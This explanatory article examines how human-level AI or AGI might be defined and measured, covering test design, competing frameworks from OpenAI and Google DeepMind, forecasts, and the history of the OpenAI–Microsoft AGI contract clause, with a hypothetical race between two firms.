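# Human-level AI: identifying the threshold, and how competing firms and states approach it

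## Human-level AI and the question of who reaches it first

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks, such as writing, calculating, planning, programming or diagnosing an illness from a patient's notes. It is most often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though writers use that term for quite different levels of ability. They disagree about which humans a system has to match, on which tasks and how reliably. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

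Several of the world's largest companies say they are trying to build human-level AI, and many people describe the effort as a race. Scholars of international security use the word too. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) contributed to a volume from RAND, an American policy research organisation, titled *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A race normally has a finish line, but it is much less clear that there is a definite point at which human-level AI has been reached.

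### Where the terms come from

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early attempt to draw such a line. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and put a game in its place. In the game's first form, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions them both and reads their typed answers. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about which of them is the woman; the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. (That figure was a forecast. Turing did not offer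 it as a pass mark.)

Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to machines. A machine might do something that should be called thinking and still lose because it thinks differently from a person, just as slow arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a computer. Passing the test has also settled little. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a paper about the kind of system, trained on vast amounts of text, that underlies ChatGPT. *AGI*, an overview of the term's definitions by the testing organisation METR, cites the paper as evidence that people struggle to tell machine-written text from human writing, but still treats AGI as hypothetical.

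Other researchers looked at jobs instead of conversation. Nils Nilsson, one of the pioneers of AI, proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Someone would still have to choose what percentage of jobs counts as reaching human level. *agi (disambiguation)*, a jasmi.news essay on the history of these terms, quotes Nilsson's proposal at length.

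The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Its main subject was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products, and copies of themselves, at the scale of molecules. Gubrud feared that this would upset the military balance between states, and he argued that advanced AI could do the same. He defined AGI as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can gather general knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems had to be able to replace people in tasks like running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious.

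Gubrud, who wrote the first known definition of AGI, doubted that machines would remain level with people long enough for anyone to notice. He reasoned that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a computer that reasoned as well as a person would not tire, could work directly with fast processors and databases, and could be copied without another twenty-year education. He expected real systems to develop in varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

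The phrase did not catch on until others invented it again. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities, as opposed to "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) used the term for a body of research that aimed at "engineering general intelligence in the short term". The term was a label for the field and the people in it, and Goertzel acknowledges that it is weak as a more exact concept, because no real system will ever be totally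 general and, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, made AGI a corporate goal. Its 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is now probably the most quoted definition, and it moves the comparison from Turing's typed conversation to the labour market. A system that merely equalled human workers would not meet it. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, also from OpenAI, instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet this second definition but not the first. It might be smarter than most people by any ordinary standard and still do badly at most paid work, because much of that work needs hands or because the system loses track of a job that lasts several weeks.

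The popular meaning of AGI has narrowed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, people once took AGI to cover anything a human can do, including making coffee and repairing a car. When robotics fell behind, many in the field limited the definition to tasks that a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable tasks among those. METR, however, reserves the term for AI that can do the great bulk of non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last for months. This is much harder to meet than the Charter's "most".

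*Reframing superintelligence* (2018), an EA Global conference talk, traces the idea of superintelligence from the "ultra-intelligence" of the 1960s to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the current term. Bostrom meant machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and he treated human-level AI as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. Companies use the word more loosely. Meta's 2026 annual report describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*. That seems hard to distinguish from OpenAI's description of AGI as "generally smarter than humans". The two rivals may therefore be using names meant for separate stages to describe much the same level of ability.

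### Who is building such systems in late 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (November 2026) names the first four as spending heavily on more capable systems. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have said that they intend to build AGI. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, told Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) that Meta and Anthropic have been clear about this as well. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI", while Meta prefers "superintelligence". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", but criticised colleagues in the industry who treat it as inevitable and regard safety as the only remaining problem.

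Firms are more guarded when they write to investors. Caporal reports that of 515 large American-listed companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence" when discussing its own business. This is weak evidence about what the other companies are attempting, but it means most talk of building human-level AI comes from interviews, essays and social media posts, where nobody has to commit to a definition.

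The best-known Chinese developer aiming for AGI is DeepSeek, which has declared this goal, as its American competitors have. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI also develop large general-purpose models. All four have made open-weight releases, meaning they have published a model's trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) so that anyone can run and modify it. Full open source also includes the code and data behind the model. Open-weight developers complicate the idea of a race, because when one of them publishes a model's weights, its competitors can use the model too.

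Governments pay for research and computing centres, buy AI systems for ministries and armed forces, and regulate what firms may sell at home or export. The US and Chinese governments have the most direct stake, because the developers named here are based in those two countries or, in Google DeepMind's case, belong to a company that is. Gubrud expected roughly this arrangement for molecular manufacturing, with industry doing much of the work while governments and armed forces stimulated and coordinated national efforts. States vary greatly in how far they direct the work and how far they simply buy the product.

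### What a race presupposes

Calling this a race assumes that competitors can recognise the end point and that there is a prize for arriving first. Economists and strategists call the extra benefit of arriving first rather than second a first-mover advantage. If that benefit is large, each competitor has a reason to hurry and be less cautious. But this reasoning depends on a threshold, a stated level of performance or effect that a system either has or has not reached, and there is little agreement on where it lies. In the Scienceline article, the journalist Alissa de Chassey writes that "no one is even sure where the finish line is".

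In a hypothetical case, two firms, Alder and Birch, are both working towards AGI. In March, Alder announces that it has succeeded because its system outperforms the average professional on 620 of the 1,000 paid computer tasks its engineers had listed. Alder's definition, like OpenAI's, sets the threshold at "most". In July, Birch makes the same announcement. It defines AGI as the ability to learn an unfamiliar office job as fast as a capable adult, and its system has done this in all twelve jobs Birch tried. Alder's system cannot do this because it is poor at anything outside its training. Birch's system learns quickly but becomes only competent, and it beats the average professional on only 450 of Alder's 1,000 tasks.

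Alder was first by date, but Birch replies that Alder has not reached human-level AI at all. More testing will not settle the dispute, because the firms disagree about what "human-level" means. Both sets of results are correct, and each firm can accept the other's figures.

The benefits of winning are just as uncertain. Some, such as investment, publicity and perhaps a government contract, go to whoever makes a believable announcement. Others depend on what the system can do. If it could do the work of AI researchers, its owner might use it to build a better successor and pull further ahead, whether or not anyone called it human-level. If Alder's 620 tasks consisted largely of bookkeeping, translation and customer service, Alder would have the title and four months of extra sales, but Birch, or a third firm that has announced nothing, might be the first to build a system that can do AI researchers'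 work.

Now suppose that Alder and Birch had signed an agreement a year earlier that once either of them reached AGI, both would stop training larger models for six months while outside inspectors examined the risks. In March Alder asks Birch to stop. Birch answers that nobody has built AGI yet, and Alder will not stop alone. In July Birch asks for the pause, but Alder points to the 450 tasks and refuses, so the inspections never begin. Each firm has a motive to use a low threshold for AGI when it is claiming the prize and a high one when the pledge would bind it, and the term is vague enough to allow both.

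The case has real parallels. In September 2026 the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI both said that AGI had arrived, or probably had. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or a test. The pledge also has a precedent. In its Charter, OpenAI warns of late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

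To apply that trigger, OpenAI would have to estimate how far a rival is from the threshold, probably without seeing the rival's unreleased models. It would also need to know which threshold was meant, because the "most economically valuable work" and "generally smarter than humans" thresholds could be reached years apart. The Charter leaves such details to case-by-case agreements. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, does not repeat the commitment. Altman expects that the company will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not say what level of AI ability would require this.

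Rivals can race without an agreed finish line. Gubrud thought a race for molecular manufacturing would begin once the goal seemed achievable with, say, five years of effort, which requires only a shared belief that something important is near. He considered it implausible that anyone would gain a lead large enough to disarm every rival, but he still regarded the fear of such a lead as the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. If he was right, an unclear threshold might make matters worse, because nobody could show a nervous competitor that the decisive moment was still a long way off.

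The jasmi.news essay argues that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons, "where you either have it or you don't". It predicts that some company will declare success and others will contest it, while the outside world looks much the same as it did the day before. On that view, the competition resembles ordinary rivalry in an industry whose products keep improving, and the value of a lead depends on its size and how long it lasts. A firm that believes the first to reach AGI will win everything has reason to cut safety testing to get there a week early. A week's lead is worth much less to a firm that expects the competition to continue at higher levels of ability.

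## How a test for human-level AI is built

Alder and Birch, the two imaginary firms, could accept each other's results and still disagree because each had built its own test. Anyone building such a test must decide which people the system must match and on which tasks, how to combine the scores, how reliably the system must succeed, and what tools, time and money it may use. Each decision can change the date on which AI "reaches human level", even if the AI stays the same.

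Suppose Alder releases one model a year and runs each on its list of 1,000 paid computer tasks. The third model is the one that beat the average professional on 620 of them. The table shows the share of tasks each model passes under five standards (all figures are invented).

| To pass a task, the model must beat | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average adult | 58% | 71% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
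| the average professional | 34% | 47% | 62% | 75% | 85% |
| the average professional, without web search or other tools | 21% | 33% | 45% | 57% | 69% |
| the average professional, in nine attempts out of ten | 15% | 28% | 42% | 56% | 70% |
| nine professionals out of ten | 12% | 22% | 35% | 47% | 61% |

Alder sets its threshold at "most" of the tasks, meaning more than half. By that rule, it has a human-level system in year one if the system is compared with the average adult, in year three if it is compared with the average professional, and in year five if it has to beat nine professionals out of ten. Removing the tools or requiring reliable success moves the date to year four. If "most" meant 95 per cent, only the fifth model would qualify, and only against the average adult. A different list of tasks would change every number in the table.

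### Which people the system has to match

In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd points out that the leading models could already do things most people cannot, such as winning gold at the mathematics Olympiad. He does not find this very interesting, because employers hire people who have specialised in the job rather than people at random. He thinks the models should be compared with those specialists.

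The best-known attempt to specify how AI should be compared with people comes from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine existing definitions and concluded that a series of levels would be more useful than a single threshold. They took the idea from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Their scheme separates performance, how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A chess program, for example, can be far better than any human player but have no generality.

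An "Emerging" system, at Level 1, is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") means the 99th. A "Superhuman" system, at Level 5, outperforms everyone. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill. A program that writes clumsy Finnish is better at Finnish than nearly everyone on Earth, but this scale compares it only with people who are fluent in the language.

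To be rated at a given level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals to be Emerging AGI. These systems were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at most other tasks.

The scale also shows how far apart other definitions of AGI are. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing language models already were AGI, which puts their threshold at Emerging. Shane Legg's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can do fits Competent. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Exceptional. The most lenient and the strictest of these definitions are three levels apart.

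This helps explain some of the argument over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the research and consulting firm Forrester accuses independent critics of shifting the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence when they should concede that AGI is here. Forrester applies criteria it set out in August 2025. But a critic who starts from OpenAI's Charter could agree that Astra is barely competent and, for that reason, deny that it is AGI.

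Google DeepMind has since proposed a different comparison group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. This sample is meant to capture the full range of human ability, while recognizing that many useful abilities develop only with age and schooling. Legg and Morris co-authored both papers.

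The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. If 3,000 adults, ten of them doctors, take a test of medical knowledge, a system that outscores 2,970 of them is at the 99th percentile but may still know less medicine than any of the doctors. *Levels of AGI* would rate such a system only as Emerging in medicine, because every higher level compares it with people who have the skill.

### Which tasks count

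*Levels of AGI* covers cognitive tasks but not physical ones. It includes metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Its authors want tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score. They do not list these tasks, however, and they acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously until a standard set exists.

Without a list of tasks, "most tasks" could mean anything from 51 per cent to nearly all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose several grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that *Levels of AGI* treats a system as either "narrow" or "general". A system that does a third of all office tasks well does not clearly fit either category.

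*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as that of "a well-educated adult". It lists tasks for testing this, taken from the tests that psychologists give to people. Those tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on more than a century of ability testing and on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with one general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

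The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. A score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
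| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. People can easily answer the sample questions, which include the name of somebody the system met yesterday and the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia because the model has to relearn the context in every interaction. Developers often hide this by feeding the model a very long text, such as an entire program, each time they use it. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a false impression of generality. Feeding in long texts takes a lot of computing power, and it fails when a job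 depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

The test weights abilities equally, but the authors say that other weights would also be reasonable. GPT-5's score would fall to 52 per cent if memory storage counted double and rise to 63 per cent if it did not count at all. The human standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100 per cent requires mastery of every ability tested. Many college graduates would presumably fall short of it.

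There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its table is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Anyone can apply the tasks by hand, though two graders might well reach different totals. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it had the right software around it, but he doubted that it would reach 100 per cent. He also suspected that a score of 100 per cent would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

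The taxonomy in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also has ten parts, but they differ from those in *A Definition of AGI*. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The taxonomy has no separate faculty for mathematics, general knowledge, or reading and writing, the three domains in which GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points on *A Definition of AGI*. Social cognition makes up a tenth of the newer taxonomy, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gives only two points out of 100 to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. A model that is excellent at calculus but poor at understanding people would therefore look much closer to human level on *A Definition of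 AGI* than on the newer taxonomy.

The framework from Burnell and colleagues is so far a plan for a test, and they report no scores for actual models. They say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build some.

### Jagged profiles and the rule for combining scores

GPT-5's scores are an example of a jagged profile, a pattern of abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others. When a profile is jagged, the overall result can depend more on the rule for combining the scores than on the scores themselves. A system that scored 95 per cent in nine domains and 10 per cent in the tenth would look nearly human-level if judged by its average of 86.5 per cent, but far from it if judged by its minimum of 10 per cent.

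The choice can change which competitor is ahead. If that system belongs to Alder, and Birch has one that scores 80 per cent in every domain, Alder leads by 6.5 points on the average but trails by 70 points on the minimum.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that runs from one of these extremes to the other. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

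Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at p = −1 the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Alder's system gets 86.5 per cent at p = 1, about 76 with the geometric mean and about 51 with the harmonic mean. Birch's stays at 80 throughout, so it overtakes Alder's at some value of p between 1 and 0.

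Fourati then applied the formula to the scores from *A Definition of AGI*. By his figures, GPT-5 scores 58 per cent on the ordinary average (the published domain scores add up to 57), 50 per cent at p = 0.5 and zero on the harmonic mean. His own measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gives 24 per cent for GPT-5 and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, but this figure should not be taken too seriously. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. To avoid this, he replaces the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on which number he chooses. If he had used 1 per cent, the geometric mean would have been about 39 per cent.

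Fourati argues that weak spots should be penalised because human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. That is a good reason to look for bottlenecks, but it also explains why psychologists can usually add scores up without being misled, since few people excel at nine abilities and almost entirely lack the tenth. AI systems often have such uneven abilities, and a machine may have some other way round a severe weakness, so the human evidence cannot show how much that weakness should count. Fourati also notes that his 24 per cent is closer than the average is to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are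 different quantities.

His measure does show how suddenly a threshold might be reached. He considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 per cent on memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 per cent to about 55. Under a strict rule, a developer could seem to make no progress for years and then cover most of the distance with one improvement.

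Other proposals are stricter still. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) sorts tests into families such as reasoning, planning and tool use. A system's score for a family is its worst result on any set of tests within it, and the system reaches a level only if it meets the required score in every family. Alder's system would fail because of its one bad domain, which might not affect the result under the "most tasks" rule in *Levels of AGI*.

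Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their own total score. They say a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would be functionally impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Burnell and colleagues would give the system a percentile within the human sample for each of ten faculties, without calculating a total. They say a system below the median in any faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in it. This amounts to a minimum rule, since one low faculty is enough to rule a system out.

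A profile is more informative than a total and better for most purposes. But a contract or treaty that takes effect "when AGI is reached" requires a yes-or-no answer, so someone will still have to choose a rule for getting that answer from the profile.

### Reliability, tools and time

Burnell and colleagues note that an AI system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, particularly if the task has many steps. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a twenty-step job without a mistake in only about 36 per cent of attempts. A test therefore has to specify how often the system must succeed. METR, for instance, reports the length of task a system can complete at both 50 and 80 per cent success. People also make mistakes, so a fair threshold would be based on the human failure rate rather than on perfection.

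The test must also specify what help the system gets. Modern AI products combine a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They admit the odd consequence that a system counts as more intelligent when it gets better tools, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Tools can also spoil a test. For example, a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. At the very least, they say, the people in the comparison should have the same tools.

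Suppose a developer gives its model a notebook where it records what users say and looks it up the next day. Burnell and colleagues' approach would give the notebook credit, because they care about how well a system keeps track of information, not how it does so. Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider looking things up in a database a substitute for integrated memory. By their standard, the notebook might hide the model's worst weakness without fixing it.

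Some people argue that the raw intelligence for AGI already exists and only needs the right software around it. Todd disagrees because he thinks that some of the gaps are in the models' basic skills, and that if the right software does not exist yet, neither does AGI. One of his readers noted that human ability also varies enormously with tools and time. A mathematician with a pencil, or with specialist software, can do far more than one with neither, so "human-level" is ambiguous unless the test specifies the tools and time the humans were given.

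Test designers must also decide how to treat speed and cost. Burnell and colleagues observe that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, but they would measure speed alongside their ten faculties, not as one of them. *A Definition of AGI* includes speed among its ten.

### What wording does to forecasts

Forecasts of human-level AI depend on all these choices. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Some respondents estimated when it would be feasible for unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Others estimated when this would be feasible for every occupation ("full automation of labour"). The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the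 first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

The survey's date for machines that can do every occupation, 2116, should logically be no later than its date for machines that can do every task, 2047, because occupations consist of tasks. The 69-year gap must come largely from how people reacted to the wording. Perhaps "every occupation" made them think of surgeons and nursery teachers, while "every task" remained abstract. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the date when researchers expect human-level AI could have quoted 2116 from the same survey. Both figures also predate three years of rapid progress.

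The forecasting website Metaculus avoids some of this vagueness by listing exactly what a system must do. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can pass a type of Turing test, score at least 90 per cent on a test of interpreting ambiguous pronouns, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. Its question on the "first general AI system" has harder requirements: passing a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose the machine, scoring highly on programming problems and on an exam covering many subjects, and controlling a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

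In late July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. The model car requirement may account for some of the four-year gap. None of the frameworks above has a similar requirement, because they all allow a system to be AGI without a body. The harder question also has an unusual rule for the broad exam, requiring both an average of 90 per cent across all subjects and at least 75 per cent in each.

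Precise criteria let Metaculus settle its questions without a debate about the nature of intelligence, but even a good forecast on those questions may not cover what most people want to know. A system could meet every condition of the easier question and still be unable to hold down an office job.

### Whether the choice of tasks undermines every test

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no definition of AGI can be independent of the choice of tasks. He treats AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T the set of possible tasks, μ how often each task comes up, Π the scoring method and B the budget of computing power, time and tools. He sets nine conditions. The simplest, breadth, requires the system to reach a pass mark θ with a probability of at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random according to μ, so δ is the largest share of failures the test tolerates.

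Changing the mix of tasks can change the verdict. Alder's third model beats the average professional on 620 tasks and fails on 380. It succeeds 62 per cent of the time if every task is equally common, but never if the mix contains only the 380. Majumdar's proof works the same way, by putting all the weight first on a task the system can do and then on one it cannot. He is right that a claim to have built AGI is incomplete until it specifies the tasks.

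Majumdar also claims that such a verdict is fragile, because an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can overturn it. His proof shows something weaker, because it shifts a share of the weight onto tasks the system fails and works only if that share is larger than the tolerated failure rate. If a test tolerates 5 per cent failures and a system fails 1 per cent of the time, the tester would have to replace about 4 per cent of the mix with tasks the system cannot do before the system lost its status. The verdict would be as fragile as Majumdar suggests only for a system already on the borderline.

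Another theorem shows that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all possible mixes equals its score on its weakest task. Majumdar concludes that AGI cannot be defined independently of the mix. The exception is a system that passes every task on the list, because it passes whatever the mix. AI Impacts' "every task" definition requires this. It is the strictest form of the minimum rule, and a single task that systems keep failing can postpone the date at which AI meets it indefinitely.

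Majumdar's last main result is that no computer program can take the description of any AI system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. He derives this from Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science that limits what programs can determine about the behaviour of other programs. The theorem may not apply to systems with a strict resource limit, since a tester could run them until they reach it. Even if it does, it does not rule out practical tests, which try one system on a sample of tasks and accept some risk of error, as drug trials do.

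Majumdar's argument defeats absolute claims about AGI but not practical tests, and he accepts this. He writes that statements about AGI are undefined "unless accompanied by explicit formal indexing", and a claim that names its tasks, scoring and budget meets this requirement. *A Definition of AGI* comes fairly close to meeting it. The Metaculus questions come closer, although Majumdar calls predicting a date for AGI a "category error". *Levels of AGI* will not meet it until someone lists the tasks, and OpenAI's Charter does not meet it either.

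Despite these theorems, Alder and Birch could still have attached a list of 1,000 tasks, a scoring rule and a budget to their agreement. But once the list existed, each firm could train its models to do well on it, or to do slightly badly if it wanted to avoid the pause. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to the test, and they suggest rewording the questions to catch this. Burnell and colleagues want to keep the tasks secret and have an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results, which would require both firms to trust the auditor.

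## Who decides that the threshold has been crossed

An auditor could tell Alder and Birch whether a system had met their test, but only if the two had agreed beforehand who could call in the auditor and what would follow from the verdict. OpenAI and Microsoft spent almost seven years trying to settle those points in a contract. Their agreement attached legal consequences to AGI, so its history is unusually good evidence of how a declaration of AGI is handled when money depends on it.

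### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI said then that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", which meant that Microsoft's rights would stop at AGI. The programmer Simon Willison traces the wording from that announcement onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI's website later explained that the company's nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI, using the definition in the Charter. OpenAI's own board would therefore make a decision that OpenAI stood to gain from. The Charter's definition refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't list the jobs that count.

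The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test is more definite than the Charter's, but it measures earning potential rather than mental ability. A program that only designed drugs could pass if the drugs sold well enough, while a system that surpassed people at every mental task would fail if nobody could make money from it. Somebody would also have had to forecast the profits, because the test concerned the ability to generate them.

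OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a for-profit company in October 2025, and the two rewrote the clause. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. The announcement named no members and described no test. The panel could not act until OpenAI made a declaration. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, according to the copy of the announcement on invest24. The agreement also left Microsoft free to pursue AGI itself.

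In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the definition and the process had not changed. On 27 April they amended the agreement again.

| Term | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
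| Exclusivity of that licence | until AGI | none |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned |

Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the companies had dropped both the clause and the panel. Willison thought so too, but only "as far as I can tell". OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of terms, under which the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Field and Willison both relied on that phrase, because neither company mentioned AGI or the panel in its announcement.

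That phrase is enough to show that the payments no longer depend on AGI. Exclusivity has also ended, and the licence to models and products has a fixed end date. It is unclear from either announcement what became of the right to research methods, the one remaining right that depended on the panel. Microsoft's annual report of July 2026 describes its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property without attaching an AGI condition. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. The full contract is not public, but on this evidence the clause no longer applies. There are two fixed dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for the licence, and the second dates from October 2025, so it is slightly wrong to say that a single fixed date replaced the clause in April.

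Two companies that had strong reasons to define AGI precisely, and the lawyers to do it, settled on a fixed date instead. A date works well for royalties, but it would not help Alder and Birch. Their safety pause has to begin when a dangerous system exists, which could be years before or after any date they picked.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a little over four months after the amendment. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this account from the technology site The New Stack. Live Science's *OpenAI claims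 we've entered the AGI era* adds that Brockman expected people to date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He went further in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that AGI had arrived.

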